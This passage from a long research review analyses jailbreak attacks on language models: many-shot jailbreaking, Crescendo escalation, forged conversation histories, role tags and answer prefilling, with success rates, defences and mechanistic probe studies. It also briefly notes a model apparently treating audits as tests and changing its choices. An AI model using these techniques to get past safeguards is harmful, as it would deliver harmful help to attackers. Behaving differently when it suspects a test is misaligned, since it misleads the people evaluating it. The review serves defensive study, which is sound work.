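Under the power law, the answer's probability changes much more slowly than it would in a simple mixture of a harmful and a safe component. Raising it from 0.7% to 29% takes 240 more demonstrations in the invented case above, but only about two in a mixture where each demonstration multiplies the odds by e².

Bigelow and colleagues connected the two accounts by deriving their discount on later examples from the power law. Summing the power law over the first n examples gives total evidence proportional to n^(1−α), so the power s in their formula is 1 − α. With α = 0.5, a hundred examples provide only ten times as much evidence as one. The model still switches from one behaviour to the other, but over a wider range of prompt lengths.

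Some later work also fits S-shaped curves directly to success rates. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) does this for models that take images as well as text. Its curve depends on factors including the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt and the number of harm categories they cover. After fitting the curve to some combinations of these factors, the researchers could accurately predict success rates for others.

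S-shaped success rates can be consistent with a power law in the negative log-likelihood. In the invented case, the probability is close to zero up to 16 shots and passes one half by 1,024, which looks like a switch when plotted against the logarithm of the number of shots. The mixture and power-law accounts differ more clearly after the switch. In a mixture, the remaining negative log-likelihood then shrinks by a constant factor with each added demonstration, while in a power law this takes a doubling of the number of demonstrations.

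The choice of curve affects how well short tests forecast a model's response to a long prompt. Arora and colleagues tested such forecasts on small models that they had trained on artificial data, fitting each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicting the remaining 95%. The Bayesian formula had an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law, which had fitted the full curves slightly better than the other two. Forecasts for commercial models are likely to be less certain, because training on preferences between answers changed the shape of the curves, and all the formulas then fitted less well.

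### A toy account based on attention heads

Anil and colleagues also asked whether a power law could arise from the way these models are built. Language models contain many attention heads, which pass the current token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two such heads, in different layers, that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again. The paper argues that these induction heads also play a major part in less literal kinds of in-context learning.

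The toy account generalises this circuit in three steps:

1. Early layers collect the information about each demonstration at its last token.
2. A single head in a middle layer pays equal attention to all n of these tokens and averages what it finds there. If v_i is the vector for demonstration i, the result is h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n.
3. The later layers combine h_n with the final question to produce an answer.

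If the demonstrations are random draws, h_n is a sample average. It scatters around the true mean, and the typical size of the scatter shrinks as 1/√n. Small errors in opposite directions have opposite effects on the answer, so to a first approximation they cancel out on average. What remains comes from the curvature of the function that turns h_n into a probability of success, and it depends on the square of the scatter, which shrinks as 1/n. The average probability of success is therefore roughly

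P_n = P_∞ + c/n

where P_∞ is the limit for an endless prompt and c depends on the curvature and on how much the demonstrations vary. With the invented values P_∞ = 80% and c = −4, the probability is 40% at 10 shots, 76% at 100 and 79.6% at 1,000.

Attention to the special token at the start of the text can also produce the same curve. Attention heads always give this token some weight, but its share falls roughly as 1/n as the prompt grows, leaving more for the demonstrations.

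Both mechanisms explain why a power law could appear, but not how steep it is. In the usual case they give an exponent of 1, but the measured exponents vary with the task and often with model size. Anil and colleagues did not test whether either mechanism operates in Claude.

Real models also seem to use more than one kind of head. The toy account simplifies a finding from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which traced information about the demonstrated task to a small set of heads in GPT-J, an open model. These heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that these heads and induction heads were distinct but correlated in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A defence that disabled induction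 heads might therefore miss part of the mechanism, besides damaging ordinary in-context learning.

### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues used the power law to judge defences. If a defence raises only C, the attacker just needs a longer prompt. To protect the model at any prompt length, a defence would have to bring α close to zero or raise K. With K = 7, for example, the probability of a one-word harmful answer could never exceed about 0.1%.

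Anthropic's researchers first measured how the curve changed during the company's ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely at the start of the curve, but it did not reduce the exponent. One of the paper's figure captions says the intercept fell, which contradicts the main text and the caption's own statement that harmful answers became less likely.

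Reinforcement learning can also change how much of a model's probability falls on its most likely answers, and that alone might raise the measured intercept. The researchers tested this by rescaling the probabilities with different temperatures, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. The best temperature lowered the intercept only a little compared with how much it had risen during training, so this effect was not the main cause of the rise.

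Next they fine-tuned the model on examples of the attack, using prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations that covered every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers. The correct final answer was always harmless. After training on about a billion tokens, the model was less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt had few demonstrations, but adding harmful demonstrations still raised that likelihood about as fast as before. Adding harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them.

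Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model also raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged. The experimenters replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots, and the preference model penalised harmful replies. The result was the same even when attacks made up as much as half of all training prompts.

The fine-tuned model saw at most 10 demonstrations in training and at most 30 in the test, so the prediction for hundreds of shots relies on extending the curve. The experiments therefore don't show that training can't work, and Anil and colleagues leave open that a different kind of training could do better. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve in a small open model.

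Meta reported an even stronger result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a few months after Anthropic's work. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on safe answers that follow unsafe demonstrations, and states that this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks. Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest some caution, because harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The two results can both be true, because Meta counted how often the model's own answers broke its rules, while Arora and colleagues measured the probability of answers they supplied themselves.

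### Changing the prompt

Shortening the context window would be the simplest complete protection, but it would stop everyone from using long inputs. Anil and colleagues therefore tried adding text to the prompt, without changing the model.

Anil and colleagues tested Wei and colleagues' In-Context Defense by putting 20 harmful questions, paired with refusals written by Claude 2.0, before the attack. This reduced the success rate of a 205-shot prompt only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped more, but Anil and colleagues considered a defence that must grow with the attack impractical.

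Anthropic's other method was to add plain-language warnings to the prompt. Before the attack, it inserted a paragraph saying that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model should think before answering and was free to refuse. It also added a one-sentence reminder after the final question. With both in place, the attack's success rate at 205 shots fell to 2%, and it stayed low at every length tested, from 8 shots up.

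The main text describes these as results on deception requests, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% success rate here is close to the earlier test's average of 59% across the four categories at 205 shots. Deception alone had reached 73% in that test.

It is also unclear why the warnings worked so much better than the refusals. They differed in both content and position, since only the warnings included text after the final question. The experimenters did not test the two warnings separately, move the refusals to the end, or try attacks designed to counter the warnings.

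Anil and colleagues also did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful, and left this to future work. A model given a warning about trick questions might refuse harmless requests more often, especially long prompts with many legitimate examples. In Anthropic's public summary, they wrote that they were still studying such trade-offs, including for the Claude 3 models, which were new at the time. The fall from 61% to 2% is therefore strong evidence that changing the prompt can stop this attack on Claude 2.0, but not that developers could use the warnings without making the model less useful to ordinary users.

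### A test on a newer model

All the success rates in the 2024 study come from 2023 models, so they do not show how newer models respond. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested 256-shot prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded because OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so the test did not measure the model's own resistance.

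## Crescendo: a conversation that escalates step by step

A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless question on a topic related to the harmful goal. Each later message asks the model to develop part of its last answer, so the requests approach the goal in small steps. Because no single message states the goal, a filter that reads each message alone may find nothing to block. A filter has much more to detect in a 256-shot prompt, which contains hundreds of harmful examples.

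Russinovich and colleagues developed the attack at Microsoft in 2024. They reported it to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself and waited three months before publishing. One of the companies worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

### The 2024 tests

The researchers first held the conversations by hand, trying 10 tasks on seven systems running GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They made up to four attempts per task. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of those 69, it also set off an output filter in the Gemini app, and the researchers confirmed the success through the API without the filter. The tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making an illegal drug, so the total counts very different harms equally.

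They then automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote each message after reading the target's last reply, and two further GPT-4 judges decided whether the attack had succeeded. A run could last 10 rounds. If the target refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried another, up to 10 times. The researchers did ten runs for each of 50 AdvBench requests and compared the results with those of other attacks:

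| Attack | GPT-4: average run | GPT-4: at least one run in ten | Gemini Pro: average run | Gemini Pro: at least one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56% | 98% | 83% | 100% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 100 demonstrations | 37% | 86% | 35% | 88% |
| A second model rewords the request (PAIR) | 40% | 76% | 33% | 80% |
| A series of questions planned in advance (CIA) | 36% | 82% | 42% | 92% |

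The two ways of counting can produce very different results. A request that works in only 20% of runs has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent runs. On GPT-4, Crescendo's success rate was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than those of other attacks. The paper's abstract reports this lead as 29% to 61% because it divides the difference by Crescendo's own rate.

On 100 HarmBench requests, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 63% of runs and many-shot jailbreaking in 39%. The many-shot prompts were probably weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic had used a private model to write its demonstrations, and the public substitute it suggested did not produce usable ones, so Russinovich and colleagues took examples from another dataset. They also used 100 demonstrations instead of 128, partly to save space in the context window. Crescendo could also react to the target's replies and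 recover from refusals, whereas a many-shot run is a single query.

The versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion weights were about equally vulnerable to Crescendo, which surprised the researchers. In Anthropic's many-shot tests, larger models had often taken fewer demonstrations to jailbreak.

When the researchers took messages that had worked on one model and sent them to another, the attack still succeeded on most tasks, but less often than when the program adapted to its target. On two of the hardest tasks, the replayed messages almost never worked. A developer who tests a new model only with recorded conversations will therefore underestimate the risk.

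Russinovich and colleagues also tested two defences on GPT-4, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, which wrap every user message in instructions to put safety first. Both reduced the attack's success on some of the harder tasks, such as instructions for making a toxin, but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation. Allowing more rounds and more retries partly restored the attack's success rate. Anthropic's warnings had worked much better against many-shot prompts. One possible reason is that a reminder about harmful requests helps less when the latest request looks harmless.

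### How it differs from many-shot jailbreaking

In Crescendo, the model itself writes a few examples of compliance that go from mild to severe, whereas Anthropic's many-shot prompts contained many forged examples in random order. Most of the automated Crescendo attacks needed fewer than five rounds.

If p_t is the chance that the model goes along with step t, given the conversation so far, the chance of getting through all T steps is

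p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The attack works if each step is small enough for the model to accept after the previous ones. If a model had a 90% chance of accepting each of four steps, for example, the attack would succeed 66% of the time, even though the same model might answer the direct request only once in a thousand tries.

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much the earlier steps matter, using a three-message conversation that led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured the probability that the model's reply to the last message would begin with "Sure", which usually meant compliance, rather than "I", which usually began a refusal. The probability was 99.9% with both earlier exchanges included and 17.3% without the first one.

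Another version kept both earlier exchanges, but the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to it as the original had. The probability fell below 1%. If the earlier replies worked only as examples of compliance, this change should have mattered much less. The replies also seem to put the harmful content into the conversation so that the user doesn't have to state it.

When the researchers also gave the model its previous answer one sentence at a time, the probability of "Sure" generally rose with each added sentence, except when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. The probability still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect did not depend on any one part of the answer. These results come from a single, fairly harmless example on a 2023 model, and the first word of a reply only roughly indicates what follows.

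Giving one harmful answer may make a model more likely to answer unrelated harmful requests. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used older attacks to ask 15 models 320 harmful questions, then followed each one with ten unrelated harmful questions, asked plainly. On average, the models answered a further 9% to 12% of the questions they had not answered in the first round. But each question came up about ten times in the second round, so part of the gain may be due to repeated tries.

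Deleting refusals probably also helps the attack, because in Wolf and colleagues' theory each refusal is evidence for the model's well-behaved component. Russinovich and colleagues' program deleted each refusal along with the message that prompted it, then tried again. When they allowed no retries on GPT-4, the attack still succeeded in every run of one misinformation task, but a hate-speech task became much harder. A provider that keeps refusals in the conversation might therefore stop some escalating attacks, though a user can always open a new chat.

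### The comparison with human persuasion

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which getting someone to agree to a small request makes them more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern well, but it does not show that people and models comply for the same reason.

A common explanation for the human effect is that people want to act consistently, or start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. The Crescendo experiments did not test for anything similar in a model, and in-context learning could produce the same pattern without it. The human effect also requires that the person agreed to the small request, or at least believes they did, whereas a forged reply with the same words and tags would affect a language model just as a real one would.

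The comparison also does not show that the attack works because of its gradual order. The researchers left out a message, which changed the content of the conversation as well as its order. To test the effect of order alone, they would have had to present the same exchanges in a different order.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

Since 2024, researchers have published many other multi-turn attacks, often with higher success rates than Crescendo. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested whether these attacks were stronger or had only benefited from more attempts and more lenient judges. They ran Crescendo and four other attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, always using Qwen2.5-32B to write the messages and GPT-4o to judge the answers.

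Each attack first ran roughly as its developers had intended, with up to 50 exchanges with the target and its own judging instructions. Then Zhang and colleagues limited all of them to 10 exchanges, at most three retries of a message and no fresh starts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different sets of judging instructions all led to that verdict. The success rates on GPT-5 were:

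| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Under the strict conditions, the ranking almost reverses, and Crescendo moves from last place to second. It came first under those conditions on the three other models in this comparison, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. The reported success rate for Chain of Attack fell from 81% to 11% on the same target model.

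Retries greatly raise the success rate because the conversation has to get through every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. With one try per step, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. With up to four independent tries per step, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the attack succeeds 72% of the time. A success rate for a multi-turn attack therefore means little without the number of tries allowed.

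The larger budget in the table gave Crescendo only more retries, while the other four attacks also got extra plans to choose from or fresh starts with a new plan. This may be why Crescendo looks unaffected by the budget. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues repeated whole attacks that used Crescendo's way of writing messages, and the share of requests that had succeeded at least once rose quickly over the first few runs. In 2024, ten runs raised Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 from 56% to 98%.

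The choice of judge had the largest effect on Foot-in-the-Door. On GPT-4o, with the full budget, the attack's success rate was 87% according to its own judge and 18% when all three judges had to agree. For Crescendo, the rate fell only from 74% to 65%. Requiring agreement is a stricter test, but all three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share some errors.

Foot-in-the-Door is named after and modelled on the psychological technique, but it came last on both OpenAI models under the strict conditions. It plans its messages in advance, as do Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker, while Crescendo and X-Teaming generate each message in response to the model's last reply. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks, replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages lowered its success rate substantially, while changing the retry rules had more moderate effects.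 These results suggest that using the model's answers matters more than increasing the severity in small steps, although the attacks differ in other ways too.

### Success rates by model

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 models with Crescendo, X-Teaming and a combination of the two. They allowed five turns and 20 exchanges with no fresh starts, and used the strictest of the three judges. These are the results for 12 of the models:

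| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36% | 40% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 62% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58% | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 40% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 56% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 73% | 82% |
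| GPT-4o | 79% | 82% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% | 96% | 99% |

With 159 requests, chance alone can move a rate by up to about 8 points in either direction, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that resistance to one multi-turn attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Crescendo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on about a fifth of the requests, while X-Teaming rarely did, so a developer who tested the model only with X-Teaming would overestimate its resistance.

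The rates for commercial models describe the whole service, which may include filters, so they don't measure safety training alone. Every model in the table except GPT-4o is much newer than those in the 2024 study, and the attack still works on all of them to some extent.

The three defences that Zhang and colleagues tried against the combined attack on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o gave modest protection at best. Two process the model's input or output, and the third, NBF, follows the whole conversation and tries to stop it from becoming unsafe. The attack succeeded 79% to 86% of the time with these defences, compared with 89% on Llama and 84% on GPT-4o without them.

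### Anthropic's own tests in 2026

Developers also run multi-turn tests before releasing a model, and may report them in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually towards harm. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's policy experts specify the user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

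The tests on child safety show how different single requests and conversations can be:

| Model | Safe answers to single harmful requests, API | Appropriate conversations, API | Appropriate conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% | – |

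The API tests used no system prompt, while the claude.ai tests used the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. The differences between models on the API are within the margin of error, but the gap between single requests and conversations exceeds it. If Fable 5.1 failed independently on 0.1% of messages, only 1% of ten-message conversations would include a failure, compared with the 16% that Anthropic measured. The two tests use different requests and grading rules, so escalation may not explain the whole gap.

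According to Anthropic, the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and then gave specific details on topics such as grooming tactics. Anthropic adds that protective literature already contains this level of detail, so the answers would not meaningfully help an offender.

In other areas, the model did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but it did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before the user's intent was clear, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A Crescendo attack tries to cause the second failure. Anthropic says these problems were not widespread and that the claude.ai system prompt partly corrected them, but it still wants to improve how well the model keeps to a safety judgement over a long conversation.

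Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports better multi-turn results than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse ones on surveillance and influence operations. Trends across such cards are hard to read because the tests change. Anthropic updated its surveillance test conversations for Sonnet 5 in June. For Fable 5.1, it introduced a new set of 160 conversations on influence operations, in which even partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure.

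The scores above leave out the safeguards that Anthropic runs in its products, such as real-time monitoring. Fable 5.1 did much better in tests with safeguards in place, all on cybersecurity. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan held conversations about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 never produced a complete one on its own.

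In 10 sessions, however, Trajectory Labs' testers got useful pieces by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. In four of these, they eventually obtained an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. As in Crescendo, the attack is hard to defend against because the goal does not appear in any one message. Here the testers could also spread the work over separate conversations and models, so even checking a whole conversation would not always reveal the goal.

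Simulated users may also fail to represent real ones if the model recognises the test. There is some reason for concern about the successor to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A critical post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of transcripts from its alignment audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audit is separate from the misuse conversations, and the post points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

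## What escalation does inside the model, and whether one prompt is enough

The Crescendo tests measured only what models wrote, so they don't explain why the models complied. One possible explanation is that, after a harmless-looking conversation, a model no longer encodes its own harmful answer as harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with ordinary safety training and one with further training using a defence known as circuit breakers.

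They studied the models' representations, the vectors of internal activations that encode text. In Llama 3 8B, each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers at every layer. The vector depends on the token and on everything before it, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The same answer can therefore have different representations after different conversations.

### How the probe works

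A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's representations. Bullwinkel and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples, each a single request with an answer.
2. They ran every example through the model and stored the vectors of the answer's tokens. For the ordinary model they used the last layer, and for the other model layer 20, where the circuit breakers act.
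3. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the vectors to tell which came from harmful examples, and tested it on the other 20%.

The probes correctly classified 99.7% of the test vectors for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers. These figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by answer, so tokens from one answer could be in both the training and the test set. The model with circuit breakers had also learned to separate these two datasets. Still, the probes clearly distinguished harmful from harmless answers when each answer followed a single request.

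### The same answer after more conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues then held five successful Crescendo conversations by hand, with goals such as a phishing email and a drug recipe. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. If p_i is the user's i-th message and r_i the model's reply, the input with the last k of n exchanges is

p_(n−k+1), r_(n−k+1), …, p_n, r_n

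The model receives only the last message and the answer when k = 1, and the whole conversation when k = n. For each value of k, the probe classified every token of r_n, and the researchers recorded the percentage it labelled harmful.

In both models, this percentage tended to fall as k increased, usually most sharply between one exchange and two. With the whole conversation included, the answers were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. The conversation about firearms did not show the sharp early drop, perhaps because it was unlike the harmful examples in the probe's training data. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the percentage was much higher in every case, even though the answer was the same.

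Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no message contains much explicitly harmful content. The model's representations would then stay in a region associated with harmless text, and nothing would trigger a refusal. By the last message, the conversation would contain all the context the model needs to write the harmful answer.

The evidence for this is still thin. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study can't show whether representations look different when an attack fails. The researchers also did not alter the representations to see whether refusals came back, which would have tested cause and effect.

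It is also unclear exactly what the probe measures. It was trained only on single exchanges, and an answer at the end of a long conversation differs from those in more than how harmful the model represents it to be. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their comparisons did not include a control that put an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the same harmful answer. If the percentage fell just as far in that control, the probe would be responding to length or format, not to escalation.

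Whichever explanation is right, a developer can't assume that a monitor trained on single requests will work on conversations. The results also suggest a possible remedy, which the study did not test. The probe usually labelled more of an answer harmful when less of the conversation came before it, so a developer could run the answer through the model again without the earlier exchanges and apply the probe to that second run.

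### Why circuit breakers did not stop Crescendo

Circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues developed in 2024, change how a model represents harmful text so that it can't go on producing such text even if it has begun to comply. Most safety training instead teaches a model which answers to give.

The training uses a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For each harmful example, let v be the frozen copy's representation of the answer and v′ that of the model in training. The penalty is

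max(0, cos(v, v′))

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training reduces the penalty to zero by turning v′ away from v. A second penalty keeps the representations of harmless examples as they were. If the model then starts on a harmful answer, its internal state no longer resembles the one that used to produce such answers, and the text may break down. In response to one direct harmful request, the model with circuit breakers produced a stream of repeated words and symbols.

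Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding by Zou and colleagues that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks the model had not seen in training to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten harmful goals, planning 20 runs per goal with up to ten turns and ten retries in each. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers.

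The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different attacks and judges, and the Crescendo program could retry after a refusal, so the gap between them doesn't reflect only the effect of using many turns instead of one. Comparing 64.2% with 54.2% is fairer because the attack and the judge were the same. With at most 200 runs per model, a gap of 10 percentage points is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance.

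The effect of circuit breakers varied widely between goals. They cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making an incendiary weapon, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email. For converting a firearm to automatic fire, the rate was higher with circuit breakers (62.5%) than without (52.9%). The figures for single goals are rough. Some runs must be missing from the count, because with 20 runs every rate would be a multiple of 5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out the five conversations for the close study by hand.

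The probe results suggest why the defence carried over so poorly. Circuit breakers act on representations that resemble those of harmful single requests, but the representations of answers in a Crescendo conversation were closer to those of the harmless examples. If that is the reason, training on harmful conversations as well as single requests might close the gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend developing defences that cover both.

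### Which part of the conversation matters

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two more tests to find which parts of a conversation change the representation of the final answer. In the first, they masked the model's earlier replies, so the final answer could draw on the user's messages but not on those replies.

In some conversations, including the one about a drug recipe, masking made the probe label more of the final answer harmful, so the model's own replies had helped make that answer look harmless. In others, masking made little difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages mattered more there. This only partly agrees with Russinovich and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test, in which the model's own previous answer clearly mattered, though that test did not examine representations.

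In the second test, they put the whole conversation up to the final answer into a single user message, without the tags that mark the assistant's turns. The probe's results were nearly identical to those for the real conversation, and the models generally still gave the harmful answer. At least in these five cases, the earlier replies had much the same effect without assistant tags, which fits the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that style can matter more than tags.

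Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the single message is impractical as an attack because the attacker has to write the assistant's replies. But attackers can get such replies from other models, as many-shot attackers do.

### Forged conversations in a single request

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested forged conversations on a larger scale. A program wrote complete conversations, including the assistant's replies, and sent each one to the target model in a single request, so the target had no chance to refuse an earlier step. The conversations build up a context for the harmful request but do not necessarily rise in severity, so the study tests the effect of a forged history rather than of gradual escalation.

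The researchers used 50 HarmBench requests and allowed up to 100 attempts at each. GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers for harm from 0 to 5. An attempt counted as a success if its answer scored at least 4, which meant the instructions were nearly complete. The attack succeeded on every request for GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and on 90% for GPT-OSS-120B. Crescendo's success rates on the same four models ranged from 56% to 78%.

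Much of the success on the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, depended on the number of attempts. The success rate rose from 40% after 10 attempts per request to 74% after 50. The two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, were already at 100% and 96% after 10. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore have protected GPT-OSS-120B somewhat, but hardly helped the other two.

Dai and Patel found that GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing after as many as 128 demonstrations. It did not resist forged conversations that a program had adapted to it over many attempts. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference, from almost no effect to complete success.

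Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 conversations that had earned the highest harm score on GPT-OSS-120B and sent them unchanged to five commercial models. The conversations succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus refused outright in 26 of the 40 cases and Sonnet in 25. The researchers credit Anthropic's safety training, but filters around the models could also have contributed. Nobody tuned the conversations for any of the five models, so the low rates don't show how well the Claude models would resist conversations adapted to them.

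### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting the same attack: the final message alone, the whole conversation in one user message, and the conversation with its role tags. The table shows how often each version got an answer with a harm score of at least 4, with the share of full scores in brackets:

| Target model | Final message alone | Everything in one user message | Conversation with role tags |
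|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% (12%) | 72% (38%) | 90% (74%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20% (4%) | 62% (20%) | 100% (96%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% (6%) | 94% (22%) | 100% (98%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% (14%) | 66% (36%) | 100% (92%) |
| Average | 37.5% (9%) | 73.5% (29%) | 97.5% (90%) |

One user message is therefore often enough, so a provider can't prevent this attack just by stopping users from inserting assistant messages.

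Part of the attack's success comes from the wording of the final message rather than from the conversation before it. The program reworded the HarmBench requests while building the conversations. GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but it answered 48% of the final messages when they were sent alone.

The role tags also appear to make a large difference, especially to how complete the harmful answers were. The researchers conclude that the structure of the conversation strengthens the attack beyond the effect of its content. This is hard to reconcile with the single-message test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the assistant tags made almost no difference.

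Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues chose their conversations. Their program made up to 100 attempts to find a conversation that worked with role tags. The same text was then tested without tags, a format the program had never adapted it to. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance of working in each format, independently. After 100 attempts, the program would have a 99.4% chance of finding one that works with tags, but that conversation would still have only a 5% chance of working without them. The true chances are unlikely to be independent, but this selection always favours the format used in the search. A fairer test would run a separate search for each format, or use conversations chosen without testing them on the target.

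The two studies also measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied a finished answer and looked at how the model represented it. Two inputs could lead to nearly the same representation of an answer and still differ in how likely the model is to write that answer in full. The evidence so far suggests that a forged history can work without role tags, though the tags may make it more effective.

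A recent test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how much words attributed to the assistant can influence its answer. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a post from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer for it, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

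Supplying the start of the model's answer differs from forging a history, because the model is still writing that answer. The attacker's text sits where a refusal would normally begin, and the model only has to continue it. Kimi's low rate of compliance with direct requests is therefore weak evidence of its resistance once an attacker controls some of the assistant's text. But Struppek and colleagues' figures do not show how much of the effect comes from the text being in the assistant's role and how much from its position. To separate the two, they would also have to test the same words at the end of the user's message.

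### Does the order of the steps matter?

The claim behind escalation is that order matters, so a request that would fail at the start works after smaller steps. The main many-shot studies can't test this because they did not arrange their demonstrations by severity, but a few newer experiments compare different orders.

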